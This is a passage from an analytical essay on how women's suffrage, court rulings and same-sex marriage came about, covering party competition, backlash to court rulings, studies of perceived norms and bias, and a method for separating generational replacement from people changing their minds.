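A party secure in power has little reason to take that risk. With 60% of the male vote, it wins without women's votes. Even if it expected 65% of women to support it, it would gain nothing it needs and would have twice as many voters to court. A party with 30% might want women's votes badly but could not pass the law. The party most likely to extend the vote is one that can still pass laws but fears losing the next election, or one that holds the balance of power between two others.

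The theory covers only countries where women gained the vote after some men already had it, which Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, estimates at 44% of the world's countries. In another 28%, a colonial power or a conqueror imposed the reform. Elsewhere women usually gained the vote together with men, or under a new constitution after a change of regime. Teele could classify the leader in office at the time of the reform in 32 countries, and these leaders were split almost evenly among left, centre and right. If the reform had depended mainly on progressive ideas about women, it is hard to see why conservatives would have presided over it so often.

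### New Jersey gives the vote and takes it back

Party competition could also lead to women losing the vote. New Jersey's constitution of 1776 gave the vote to all inhabitants worth fifty pounds, and a state law of 1790 referred to voters as "he or she". Wives could own almost nothing, so the women who voted were mostly widows and single women.

In 1797 the Federalists brought women to the polls in Essex County to vote against John Condict, a Democratic-Republican, who won narrowly. Ten years later Condict championed a law restricting the vote to white men who paid tax. Its supporters cited fraud in a recent local vote on where to build a courthouse. The law took the vote from women and Black men and extended it to poorer white men. Women had no organisation to fight it, and did not vote in New Jersey's general elections again until 1920.

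### The American West

Men in the western states and territories gave women the vote long before men in the East did. By 1915, no state east of the Mississippi had given women full voting rights (Ulrich 2020, *Woman Suffrage West to East*).

Wyoming Territory came first, in 1869, when an all-Democratic legislature passed a women's suffrage bill and a Republican governor signed it. According to Helton, in *Woman Suffrage in the West*, each party had its own reasons. The territory had about six men for every woman, so the men gave up little by sharing the vote, and some of them hoped the law would attract women settlers.

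Some Eastern politicians wanted Utah's women to have the vote because they expected women to outlaw polygamy. The Mormon leaders who controlled the territory expected women to support the church, and gave them the vote in 1870. The Mormon leaders were right, and in 1887 Congress took the vote away from Utah's women in a law against polygamy. Around the same time, Washington Territory's supreme court overturned women's right to vote there. The National Park Service's *How Women Won the West* attributes that loss to the liquor industry's fear of prohibition.

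Close party competition helped women win the vote in Colorado, where men approved women's suffrage in 1893 with the backing of the Populists, a new farmers' and workers' party. But the Populists lost the governorship in 1894, in the first election for governor in which women voted. The historian Rebecca Mead observes in *How the Vote Was Won* that no one knew how women would vote until they began voting. This is a problem for Teele's theory, because a party that cannot predict women's votes cannot count on gaining from them.

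Corrine McConnaughy (2013), in *Bringing Politics Back In*, also explains suffrage through state politics, but her account depends less on predictions of how women would vote. She argues that politicians often backed suffrage to please men who could already vote, such as members of farmers' organisations and unions that had taken up the cause. Her account fits the Populists well. It also implies that a movement has reason to win allies among men, even if no party believes forecasts of how women would vote.

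Some of the best evidence for Teele's argument comes from the South. Southern Democrats faced almost no competition after they removed Black voters from the rolls, and only three of the eleven former Confederate states ratified the women's suffrage amendment before it took effect in 1920. But white leaders also feared that another federal voting amendment would reopen the question of Black voting, so lack of competition is not the only possible explanation.

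In Texas, however, the Democrats were competing with one another. Governor William Hobby faced a popular predecessor in the party's 1918 primary, which in practice decided who would govern. Suffragists offered to rally women behind him if he got them the vote in primaries. The legislature granted this in March, about 386,000 women registered in 17 days, and Hobby won easily.

### Britain in 1918

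Many Liberal MPs in Britain favoured women's suffrage, but their party feared it. Giving women the vote on the same terms as men would have enfranchised mainly women with property, whom Liberals expected to vote Conservative. Most Conservatives would not accept giving the vote to all women.

Teele (2014) argues in *Ordinary Democratization* that suffragists got past this obstacle by making a pact with Labour. In 1912 the largest law-abiding suffrage organisation, many of whose leaders were Liberals, set up an Election Fighting Fund to help Labour candidates, and in return Labour promised to push for women's suffrage. A better-funded Labour candidate could split the anti-Conservative vote and unseat a Liberal, so refusing women the vote became riskier for the Liberals.

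Teele credits this alliance with getting women into the 1918 act, according to a summary of her work in Democratic Audit's *Militancy shines on the big screen*. But by the time the Commons voted, the three parties were sharing a wartime government and had largely stopped competing. They also had to change the franchise because men needed a year's residence at one address to vote, and millions of soldiers did not have it. A cross-party meeting, the Speaker's Conference, proposed terms that included women, and in June 1917 MPs approved the clause on women by 385 votes to 55. The alliance may have made it harder to leave women out, but such a large majority suggests that many MPs no longer saw much danger in including them.

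The limits in the act fit Teele's theory better. Men could generally vote at 21, but women had to be at least 30 and meet a property qualification, themselves or through their husbands. About 8.4 million women qualified. If women could have voted on the same terms as men, they would have outnumbered male voters. Teele argues that when conservative parties could no longer prevent reform, they tried to restrict it to women likely to support them.

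### Did the war win women the vote?

H. H. Asquith had opposed women's suffrage as prime minister, but in 1917 he told the Commons that women's work in the war had changed his mind. In the United States, President Woodrow Wilson urged the Senate in 1918 to pass the suffrage amendment as a war measure. The timing is consistent with what they said, since women gained the vote in Britain, Germany, Austria, Canada and the United States between 1917 and 1920.

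Britain's 1918 act is hard to explain as a reward for war work, though, because it excluded women under 30, who included many of the munitions workers. In the United States, Wilson's appeal to the Senate also failed by two votes the day after he made it.

Comparing countries weakens the claim further. New Zealand, Australia, Finland and Norway gave women the vote before 1914. Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden stayed neutral in the First World War and gave women the vote during it or soon after. France and Italy fought, but women there did not get the vote until the Second World War. Teele cites a study by the economist Daniel Hicks, who found that the overall link between war and women's suffrage comes mainly from European countries and the Second World War.

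The First World War probably did more to win women the vote by disrupting governments than by changing men's opinion of women. In Germany and Austria, the monarchies fell and new republics gave all adults the vote. In Canada, Robert Borden's government needed to win an election on conscription in 1917. It gave the vote to female relatives of soldiers, who could be expected to support sending more men, and the same law took the vote away from many naturalised citizens born in enemy countries. This was electoral calculation of the kind Teele describes. Borden won, and most other women gained the federal vote the following year.

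### Why French women waited until 1944

The French Chamber of Deputies voted for women's suffrage in 1919 by more than three to one, but the Senate rejected the reform in 1922 by 156 votes to 134. The Chamber passed it several more times, with no votes against in 1936, but the Senate never approved it.

The Radicals, an anticlerical centre-left party, were the strongest group in the Senate. They feared that women, who went to church more than men, would vote as their priests told them and put the Republic at risk. Some feminists shared the worry. Teele finds that suffrage movements were weaker where women who might have led them cared more about their preferred form of government than about voting. She quotes a 1922 letter in which the Chilean feminist Amanda Labarca wondered whether women's votes would help her country's liberals or the clerical party.

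German returns suggest that the Radicals were right about how women would vote. Some precincts counted men's and women's ballots separately, and Mathias Bühler and Navid Sabet used these counts to study the elections after 1918. The Social Democrats had been the main champions of women's suffrage, but women disproportionately chose Catholic parties, according to a summary in 190researchblog's *Female Enfranchisement and the Conservative Voting Gap*.

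Germany is thus a problem for Teele's theory, though it supports the Radicals' forecast. The Social Democrats had demanded votes for women since 1891, and their leaders helped grant them in 1918 with no assurance that their party would benefit. Some politicians acted on principle, or at least kept a promise after it had become a political liability.

In France, women gained the vote once opponents in the Senate could no longer block it. Charles de Gaulle's provisional government, meeting in Algiers without a Senate, granted it by decree in April 1944.

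### Swiss men decide for themselves

Swiss campaigners had to win over ordinary men as well as politicians, because changing the federal constitution required a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, the states that make up Switzerland. Studer (2003), in *Universal Suffrage and Direct Democracy*, adds that no political upheaval after 1848 had given a Swiss party or government reason to seek women's support.

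The government did almost nothing about women's suffrage for decades. Parliament asked for a report in 1919 and received nine pages in 1951, which concluded that the time was not right. The government then wanted to make civil defence service compulsory for women, and women's organisations threatened to oppose the plan under the slogan "no duties without rights". Rielle (2010), in *«Der Staat, das ist der Mann»*, recounts that the government proposed women's suffrage nine days before the 1957 referendum on civil defence, which it still lost.

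Both chambers of parliament passed the suffrage proposal by more than two to one. Rielle finds that many opponents voted for it or abstained because they wanted male voters to decide, and some openly hoped that a defeat at the polls would get rid of the issue for years. Opponents told voters that women should not have equal rights because they did no military service. They also argued that deciding laws by referendum took political skills that women lacked, and that other countries' good experience with women's suffrage was therefore irrelevant.

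On 1 February 1959, Swiss men voted against women's suffrage at the federal level by 66.9% to 33.1%. The Swiss Parliament gives the count as 654,939 to 323,727. Only Vaud, Neuchâtel and Geneva, all French-speaking cantons, had majorities in favour. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, a small rural canton in the east, *1959 Swiss referendums* records 105 votes for and 2,050 against.

Twelve years later, on 7 February 1971, the result was almost exactly reversed, with 65.7% voting yes. The number of yes votes nearly doubled to about 621,000, although slightly fewer men voted. Some of those voters had been too young to vote in 1959, but other things had also changed.

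Men could now see women voting in Switzerland itself. Vaud gave women the vote in cantonal matters on the day of the 1959 defeat, and Neuchâtel and Geneva soon followed. By 1971 ten cantons and half-cantons, including Zurich, had done so. Rielle (2010), in *Das Ende der Männerdemokratie*, reports that supporters cited this experience to answer the old predictions of upheaval. Women's voting in the cantons was close to what Anderson calls an experiment in living, and it was harder to dismiss than evidence from abroad.

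Swiss Catholics also became more supportive of women's suffrage after the Second Vatican Council of 1962 to 1965, at which the Catholic Church revised many of its positions. Koukal (2017), in *How Vatican II influenced female enfranchisement*, found that support rose more in Catholic municipalities than in Protestant ones. This is good evidence that some men changed their minds, because the council did not alter any Swiss party's electoral interests.

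A dispute over human rights led to the push for a second referendum. In 1968 the government planned to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with a reservation about women's suffrage. Women's groups protested, and on 1 March 1969 about 5,000 people marched on Bern, the capital. The upper house of parliament then blocked the plan. By December the government had proposed a new suffrage amendment, which both chambers approved unanimously in 1970.

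Seitz (2020), in *Am 7. Februar 1971 macht die Schweiz einen grossen demokratischen Schritt*, writes that opponents held back in the campaign because the amendment looked likely to pass and nobody wanted to offend women who would soon be voting. All the national parties supported it, including the farmers' party, which had opposed it in 1959. Raymond Broger, a conservative politician from Appenzell, advised men to get the matter over with and said they could vote yes without enthusiasm.

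Eleven women won seats in parliament that October, according to the Library of Congress' *50 Years of Women's Suffrage in Switzerland* (2021).

Male voters were an obstacle, but direct democracy was not the only cause of the delay. Studer cites the historian Yvonne Voegeli, who found that before the Second World War men had voted on only eight cantonal and local proposals for women's suffrage, while governments and parliaments had stopped twelve others before they reached a vote.

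### The men of Appenzell Innerrhoden

The 1971 amendment left each canton free to decide who could vote on cantonal matters. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, men decided this at the Landsgemeinde, an open-air assembly where they voted by show of hands. Only 28.7% of the canton's voters had supported the federal amendment, according to Le News' *Swiss fact* (2017).

Many women in Appenzell Innerrhoden also opposed women's suffrage. In a poll the canton held in 1969, 1,359 women were against it and 1,093 were for it, according to the canton's *Einführung des Frauenstimmrechtes (1990)*. The men refused to give women the full cantonal vote in 1973 and 1982. Theresia Rohner, a local woman, took the matter to the Federal Court, Switzerland's highest court, which waited to see what the next assembly would do. In April 1990 the canton's parliament unanimously recommended a yes, but the men voted no by about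 three to two. The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung says they dealt with the question in 28 seconds and that Rohner received anonymous threats.

After the vote, 53 women and 49 men from the canton filed complaints with the court. It had rejected similar suits over women's suffrage in 1923, 1928 and 1957, mainly because the constitution's drafters had meant only men. But in 1981 voters of both sexes had added a guarantee of equal rights for men and women to the federal constitution. The canton relied on the 1971 clause that left cantonal voting to cantonal law. *The Protection of Political Rights for Woman in the Swiss Cantons*, on legalanthology.ch, explains that the court held that this clause did not override the later guarantee. Cantons could still set their own voting age, for instance, but could not exclude women. On 27 November 1990 the court ruled that the canton's existing words for "citizens"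 covered women as well, with immediate effect.

The men might soon have accepted women's suffrage even without the ruling. After the April vote, 1,185 of about 4,500 eligible men had signed a petition for another vote, and the day before the ruling the canton's parliament had urged them to vote yes. Women first took part in the assembly in 1991, when they joined the men in voting down a proposal to abolish it.

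### Persuasion and calculation

Politicians were more often outmanoeuvred than persuaded. New Zealand's prime minister, Richard Seddon, tried to stop the 1893 suffrage bill by getting a member of the upper house to change his vote. This annoyed two opponents of the bill so much that they voted for it, and it passed by 20 votes to 18. Women voted in the election that followed, and Seddon's party won.

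Unlike a politician, a man voting in a referendum had no seat to lose or party to rescue, and he could vote no in secret. Most Swiss men voted no in 1959 and yes in 1971, so many must have been persuaded, though some, like Broger, may only have grown tired of the argument. Men in several American states also voted for women's suffrage after earlier defeats. Teele is right that women did not win by "waiting for men to wake up and realize the justice of the claim", since organised women had to keep putting the question to men.

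Electoral bargaining alone would have served a bad cause just as well. The Democratic-Republicans in New Jersey gained by excluding women, and the Democrats in Louisiana gained by excluding Black men. A party has a reason to include people only if they are numerous enough to matter and it expects their support, and neither condition depends on whether they deserve the vote.

But the bargain is hard to reverse once a large group is voting, because any party that wants to take the vote away must first win an election in which that group takes part. Women lacked this protection in the places where they lost the vote. In New Jersey few women could vote. Congress took the vote from women in Utah, and a court took it from women in Washington Territory, and those women could not vote either body out.

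## Courts and their effect on opinion

Same-sex couples could not offer a party millions of votes, as women could, but a small group can still go to court. One person can sue, and the government must then give reasons for treating that person as it does. Enslaved people and suffragists sued long before same-sex couples did, and judges sometimes left them worse off.

### Slavery and suffrage in court

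In 1769 Charles Stewart brought James Somerset, a man he held in slavery, from America to England. Somerset escaped two years later, but Stewart's men caught him and chained him on a ship bound for Jamaica, where the captain was to sell him. Somerset's godparents asked the Court of King's Bench for a writ of habeas corpus, which makes a jailer justify holding someone. In June 1772, in *Somerset v Stewart*, the chief justice, Lord Mansfield, set him free. By one report of the judgment, Mansfield called slavery "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law", meaning law that an authority has expressly laid down.

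Mansfield decided only that a master could not seize a slave in England and force him abroad, and his ruling did not apply in the colonies. Many people wrongly believed that he had freed every slave in England, and this misreading probably did more harm to slavery than the ruling itself. By 1773 a Virginia slaveholder was advertising for two runaways who he thought were heading for Britain because they imagined they would be free there. Mansfield later insisted on the narrow reading. In 1827 another English judge, Lord Stowell, held that a woman who had lived in England and then gone back to Antigua was a slave there again.

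In 1783 the chief justice of Massachusetts told a jury that slavery was inconsistent with the new state constitution, which declared all men free and equal. The 1790 census recorded no slaves in the state, though slavery had never mattered much to its economy.

The US Supreme Court sided with slaveholders in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857). Dred Scott had sued for his freedom in Missouri in 1846 because his owner, an army surgeon, had taken him to live in the free state of Illinois and then in a territory where Congress had banned slavery. Missouri judges had freed people on such grounds for decades, but the state's supreme court refused to free Scott in 1852, and seven of the nine federal justices ruled against him in 1857. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. He also held that no Black descendant of slaves, even a free one, could be a US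 citizen, so Scott had no right to sue in federal court. President James Buchanan had hoped the justices would settle the dispute over slavery, but their ruling was undone by the Civil War and the Thirteenth and Fourteenth Amendments.

One of those amendments, the Fourteenth, made everyone born in the United States a citizen and forbade the states to curtail citizens' "privileges or immunities". Virginia Minor, a suffragist in St Louis, argued that these included voting. After a registrar turned her away in 1872, she sued jointly with her husband, because Missouri did not let a married woman sue alone. In *Minor v. Happersett* (1875) the Supreme Court held unanimously that women were citizens but that citizenship did not include the right to vote. Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that if the law was wrong, it ought to be changed, but "the power for that is not with us". Suffragists went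 back to state referendums and the campaign for a constitutional amendment, which was ratified 45 years later.

### From Hawaii to the Supreme Court

Courts gave little consideration to the first same-sex couples who sued for the right to marry, in the early 1970s. Klarman (2013) recounts in *How Same-Sex Marriage Came to Be* that Minnesota's justices asked no questions when one of these cases came before them. In Kentucky, a judge told a lesbian plaintiff she could not enter the courtroom in a pantsuit.

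Three couples in Hawaii tried again in 1991. National gay-rights organisations declined to help, partly because they thought the case hopeless and partly because many activists did not want to join what they saw as a patriarchal institution. In 1993 Hawaii's supreme court unexpectedly ruled that excluding same-sex couples was presumptively unconstitutional, and sent the case back for a trial at which the state would have to show a compelling reason for the exclusion. In 1996 the trial judge found that the state had not done so. No couple had been able to marry by the time Hawaii's voters sided against same-sex marriage in 1998, by 69% to 31%.

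Meanwhile, politicians elsewhere had begun to worry that their own states would have to recognise Hawaiian marriages. In 1996 Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act by large majorities, and President Bill Clinton signed it. Under the act, no state had to recognise another state's same-sex marriages, and the federal government would not recognise them either. By 2001, 35 states had adopted their own laws or constitutional provisions against same-sex marriage.

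Vermont's highest court ruled in 1999 that same-sex couples must have the benefits of marriage, and left the legislature to decide whether to call the arrangement marriage. The legislature created civil unions instead. Klarman estimates that as many as three dozen legislators may have lost their seats over the issue.

In November 2003 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled in *Goodridge* that same-sex couples could marry. Weddings began the next May. Within the state, a proposal to reverse the ruling lost support once couples were marrying, and legislators who favoured same-sex marriage gained seats. Voters in 13 other states approved constitutional bans in 2004, and voters in ten more did so over the next two years. Most of the 2004 bans also ruled out civil unions.

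Republicans had put many of these measures on the ballot to bring religious conservatives to the polls. Ohio's ban passed by 24 percentage points on the day President George W. Bush won the state by about two points, which secured his re-election. Klarman thinks the ban may have decided the result, and notes that Bush's share of the vote among frequent churchgoers rose by 17 points from 2000 in Ohio, compared with one point nationally. This suggests the ban helped Bush, though his campaign was also courting Ohio's churchgoers in other ways.

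In 2009 Iowa's supreme court ruled unanimously for same-sex marriage. The next year, Iowa's voters removed all three justices who were up for a retention vote. No Iowa justice had lost such a vote in 50 years.

The federal courts became decisive after *United States v. Windsor* (2013). Edith Windsor had to pay $363,000 in federal estate tax after her wife died, because the federal government did not recognise their marriage. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court struck down the part of the Defense of Marriage Act that denied recognition. The ruling did not require any state to let same-sex couples marry, but federal judges used its reasoning to strike down state bans. Same-sex marriage was legal in about a dozen states when the justices ruled and in some 35 two years later. Only sixteen of these had acted through their legislatures, voters or own courts, and federal judges had ordered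 the change in the rest.

On 26 June 2015, in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court ruled, again by five votes to four, that every state must marry same-sex couples and recognise same-sex marriages performed elsewhere. The majority relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which Virginia Minor had invoked without success. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, accused the majority of "stealing this issue from the people". In *Why Liberals Shouldn’t Worry About a Backlash to the Same-Sex Marriage Ruling*, published by History News Network, Klarman answers that the dissenters regularly overrule elected bodies on subjects such as gun control and campaign finance. He adds that they gave no reason why a majority should decide about same-sex marriage but not about slavery or segregation.

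### The case against relying on judges

The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that courts can seldom produce major social reform. *Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts* (Dixon 2024), a review of the book's third edition, describes three constraints that Rosenberg sees on courts. Judges can enforce only rights they can find in the constitution, which is why Minor's case failed. They are also not fully independent of politicians, and they lack the means to carry out their own decisions.

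*Giles v. Harris* (1903), a voting case from Alabama, illustrates the last of these constraints. A Black man challenged registration rules that kept Black citizens off the rolls. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that if the white people of the state meant to stop Black citizens from voting, an order to add their names would achieve nothing. He told them to seek help from the state or Congress.

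Rosenberg accepts that a ruling can work if other people reward compliance or penalize refusal. It can also work if businesses can supply what the court has permitted, or if officials who already want to act can use the ruling as an excuse.

Klarman, a legal historian, also argued that rulings can set a cause back by provoking *backlash*, in which a gain for one side hardens the opposition. His main example was *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. White Southern voters reacted by electing extremists, although the violence that followed eventually turned Northern opinion in favour of civil rights laws. In 2005 he wrote that rulings like the one in Massachusetts "mobilize opponents, undercut moderates, and retard the cause they purport to advance". Rosenberg made much the same point in the 80 pages on same-sex marriage that he added to his 2008 edition.

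Some supporters of gay rights agreed. The historian John D'Emilio called the campaign for same-sex marriage "an unmitigated disaster" because it had led to so many new antigay laws. According to Harvard Law School's *The Courts and Public Opinion*, Klarman also thought the lawsuits might have drawn attention away from efforts to pass a federal law against job discrimination. Congress never passed one, but in 2020 the Supreme Court held that the existing ban on sex discrimination already protected gay workers.

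### Did the rulings set the cause back?

The state bans were setbacks because they stopped legislatures from later allowing same-sex marriage by an ordinary vote. They ended no existing marriages, since no state had allowed same-sex couples to marry before Massachusetts. Public support kept rising despite the bans, and same-sex marriage was legal nationwide less than twelve years after the Massachusetts ruling. This counts against the longer-term part of Klarman's 2005 argument, which implied that the cause would take many years to recover.

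Keck (2009), in *Beyond Backlash*, had already argued that the critics were counting only the losses. Before the Hawaii ruling, no state legislature had passed even a limited domestic partnership law. Between 1997 and 2008, legislators in 12 states voted to expand the rights of same-sex couples. Keck argues that they did so because the lawsuits had made domestic partnerships look like a moderate compromise. In 1997, Hawaii's legislature gave same-sex couples more rights than they had anywhere else in the country, though far fewer than married couples had. The early victories also encouraged other people to sue, and one lawyer, Mary Bonauto, worked on both the Vermont and Massachusetts cases.

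By 2013 Klarman had come to a similar view. He still thought the rulings had caused a fierce short-term backlash, but judged that the lawsuits had probably helped in the longer term. They got people talking about same-sex marriage and led more gay couples to want something they had assumed they could never have. They also produced thousands of married couples whose neighbours could see that nothing terrible had happened. A reviewer of his book in The New York Review of Books thought he still gave the backlash too much weight.

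After *Obergefell*, Klarman correctly predicted that the ruling would not produce a backlash like the one against *Brown*. Opponents of same-sex marriage had outnumbered supporters by at least three to one at the time of the Hawaii ruling and by about two to one at the time of the Massachusetts ruling, but by 2015 about 60% of Americans supported it. He also pointed out that a gay couple's marriage hardly affects their neighbours, and that clerks have no discretion over who gets a licence, whereas school officials had been able to evade *Brown* for years.

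This explanation does not easily fit *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), in which the Supreme Court struck down the laws against interracial marriage that 16 states still had. In a Gallup poll the next year, only 20% of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people, yet the ruling provoked no campaigns comparable to those of 2004. The small effect of interracial marriages on neighbours cannot explain the difference, because the same-sex marriages in Massachusetts hardly affected neighbours either.

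A better explanation may be that in 2004 well-organised groups and a national party stood to gain from a fight. *Elite Mobilization* (2019) argues that most of what people call backlash against gay rights comes from leaders and organisations that already opposed those rights and mobilise voters who already agree with them. It uses the vote on Iowa's judges as a hard test, because journalists and scholars had treated it as a classic popular backlash. Bob Vander Plaats, who had just lost the Republican primary for governor, led the campaign to remove the judges. Records of campaign donations and of how many voters left the question about the judges blank fit the theory that leaders drove the result.

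Most opinion surveys support this account, but not all do. *Elite Mobilization* cites earlier research that found Americans became less accepting of gay relationships after *Goodridge* and after a Supreme Court ruling the same year that struck down laws against gay sex. A later study looked for a similar reaction to the rulings of June 2013. According to UC Irvine's *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash* (2015), the researchers surveyed more than 2,400 people earlier that month and repeated the survey in the three days after the rulings. They found no significant change, even among groups that openly disagreed with the decisions. The second survey was late enough to detect immediate anger at the rulings, but too early to detect the effect of an organised campaign.

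Ohio's 2004 ban on same-sex marriage affected couples there in the same way whether voters had changed their minds or merely turned out in greater numbers. The difference mattered more later, because support for same-sex marriage would have been unlikely to keep rising if the state bans had reflected growing hostility.

Rosenberg gives the courts little credit even for *Obergefell*, arguing that the justices followed majority and elite opinion and "brought outliers up to the national standard". That is broadly right, but it understates what the ruling did for people in the outlying states. In 2013 the statistician Nate Silver projected that Mississippi would be the last state to reach a majority in favour of same-sex marriage, in about 2024. Even then, without the ruling, supporters would have had to repeal a constitutional ban that 86% of voters had approved.

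### What people thought others thought

A ruling might also change minds directly. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested this in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017). They measured people's own attitudes separately from *perceived norms*, meaning what people believed other Americans accepted.

Before *Obergefell*, researchers ran an experiment with 1,673 people, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*. Some participants read a made-up expert opinion that a ruling for same-sex marriage was very likely, and others read that it was very unlikely. Those led to expect a favourable ruling thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and they also expressed more favourable attitudes themselves.

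Tankard and Paluck then surveyed a different group of 1,063 people five times in the months before and after the real ruling. Just after it, participants' estimates of public support jumped, as did their belief that support would keep growing. Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) notes that the rise was still there weeks later. But people's own attitudes did not reliably change. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms* adds that liberals and conservatives revised their estimates of others' views by similar amounts.

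Participants in the experiment read a randomly assigned forecast, so the forecast must have caused the difference between the groups. But reading a forecast differs from living through a ruling. The repeated survey covered the actual ruling and followed the same people, so a change in respondents cannot explain the result. However, it had no comparison group, because the ruling reached the whole country at once. Some of the jump may have come from the celebrations and news coverage that week. The surveys also covered only a few months, so they cannot show whether attitudes changed later.

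That later change is plausible, because people often adjust their behaviour, and sometimes their opinions, to what they think is normal. Someone who still disapproved of same-sex marriage in July 2015 might have become less willing to say so at work. Their children and colleagues would then have heard less disapproval.

### Anti-gay bias before and after legalisation

The psychologist Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) looked for slower changes in attitudes. Sloat reports in *Same-Sex Marriage Legalization Actually Changed Americans' Level of Bias* that they used 949,664 responses collected between 2005 and 2016 by Project Implicit, a website where visitors rate their feelings towards different groups and take timed tests meant to reveal unconscious bias. They also used a national election survey of 10,870 people, conducted in 2008, 2012 and 2016, which asked how warmly people felt towards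 gay men and lesbians.

In the 35 states where same-sex marriage became legal before *Obergefell*, anti-gay bias was already falling or level before legalization, and it fell about twice as fast afterward. In the other 15 states, bias rose after that 2015 Supreme Court decision imposed same-sex marriage.

The study's main strength is that states legalised same-sex marriage at different times over eleven years. A popular television show or a president's speech reaches every state at once, so if bias starts to fall faster in each state around its own legalisation date, legalisation is a more likely cause. But legislators may act when local opinion is already changing quickly, in which case the change in opinion would have led to the law. Eric Hehman, the study's senior author, says in McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* that the effect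 may go in both directions.

People also chose to visit the website, and different people visited each year. Flores and Barclay avoided the second problem in *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization* by interviewing the same people more than once over the period of the 2013 rulings. Anti-gay attitudes fell most among residents of states that introduced same-sex marriage at the time, and there was little sign of backlash.

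The rise in bias in the 15 states is harder to interpret. Hehman told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that people resist a law "imposed upon you from afar", and he suspects the effect was temporary. But federal judges had also imposed same-sex marriage on more than half of the 35 states where bias fell faster, so outside imposition cannot be the whole explanation. The 15 states were also among the most conservative in the country, and the data end in 2016, little more than a year after the ruling, a period that included a bitter presidential election. The election may have contributed as much to the rise as the ruling did.

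Ofosu's results are compatible with Tankard and Paluck's. A national survey could show no change in attitudes if attitudes were improving in some states and worsening in others, or changing too slowly to show up within a few months.

### Rulings for bad causes

If a ruling can make people think a view is normal, a wrong ruling can do the same for a bad view. Hehman says laws targeting a group might increase bias against it. In Tankard and Paluck's experiment, people who expected the Court to reject same-sex marriage also thought fewer Americans supported it.

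Court procedure should favour better-supported causes, since each side must give reasons and let the other side question its witnesses. In the lawsuit over California's ban, the judge asked the lawyer defending it how same-sex marriage would harm marriages between men and women, and the lawyer answered that he did not know. Campaign advertisements rarely face such questioning. But judges reason from a legal text and their own assumptions, and they can give reasons for unjust rulings. Taney's opinion in *Dred Scott* was long and full of historical argument, and the justices who upheld compulsory sterilisation gave reasons as well.

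A court can also refuse to hear someone. Taney refused to hear Scott, and Missouri law would have barred Virginia Minor's suit if her husband had not joined it. In 2022 lawyers for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, cited Somerset's case when they asked New York's highest court to release her. The court refused by five votes to two, holding that habeas corpus protects only human beings.

### The law at the end of 2026

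Same-sex marriage is legal throughout the United States, but its protection still depends largely on *Obergefell*. In June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion that it had recognised in 1973, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court should reconsider *Obergefell* too. Congress responded that December with the Respect for Marriage Act, which repealed the Defense of Marriage Act. The new act requires the federal government and every state to recognise a same-sex marriage that was valid where the couple married, but it does not require any state to perform same-sex marriages.

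In November 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal from Kim Davis, a former Kentucky county clerk who owed damages for denying a same-sex couple a marriage licence in 2015. She had asked the justices to overturn *Obergefell*. Their refusal left *Obergefell* in place but set no precedent, so they remain free to hear another challenge to it.

On 3 November 2026, Virginia's voters approved an amendment removing the ban on same-sex marriage that the state had added to its constitution in 2006. The amendment takes effect on 1 January 2027 and forbids the state to refuse a marriage licence because of sex, gender or race (McFall 2026, *State constitutions with same-sex marriage restrictions after Virginia vote*). Nevada's voters removed a similar ban in 2020, and voters in California, Colorado and Hawaii removed theirs in 2024. When Virginia's amendment takes effect, the number of state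 constitutions that restrict same-sex marriage will fall from 27 to 26.

Officials cannot enforce these restrictions while *Obergefell* stands. If the justices overturned it, many states could stop marrying same-sex couples, who would then have to marry elsewhere and rely on the 2022 act for recognition at home. Such provisions can remain in law for decades. Alabama kept a ban on interracial marriage in its constitution until 2000, 33 years after *Loving*, and about 40% of those who voted on the repeal opposed it.

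## Generational turnover and people changing their minds

One possible explanation for results like Alabama's vote on interracial marriage is that people hardly ever accept a moral change they grew up opposing, so reformers have to wait for them to die. The physicist Max Planck similarly thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If moral opinion works this way, campaigns matter mainly for what they teach the young.

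Same-sex marriage is the only one of the three histories where we can properly test the roles of generational turnover and people changing their minds. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) reports that American support rose from 27% in 1996 to 42% in 2004, 61% in 2016 and 71% in 2022. Some of the people who opposed it in 1996 had died by 2022, and others had changed their minds. Sociologists can estimate how much each contributed to the rise.

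### Separating deaths from changes of mind

A *cohort* is all the people born in the same span of years. Average opinion can change through *cohort replacement*, when older cohorts die and younger ones reach adulthood, or through *intracohort change*, when members of a cohort change their minds. In 1989, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published a simple method for separating the two. It needs surveys, repeated over many years, in which random samples of the public answer the same question and give their year of birth.

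The researcher takes all the answers, scores each as 1 for support or 0 for anything else, and finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit

support = *a* + *b* × (survey year) + *c* × (birth year).

Here *b* is the yearly change in support among people born in the same year, and *c* is the difference in support, within one survey, between people born a year apart. Then

- intracohort change = *b* × (years from the first survey to the last)
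- cohort replacement = *c* × (rise in the average birth year of the adults surveyed).

Suppose, with invented figures, that support rises by 1 percentage point a year within each birth year, and is 0.5 points higher for each later birth year. Over 20 years, intracohort change (people changing their minds) adds 20 points. In an ageing population, the average birth year rises by less than 20 years over that period. If it rises by 14, generational replacement adds 7 points. Support then rises by 27 points in total, and people changing their minds account for 74% of the rise.

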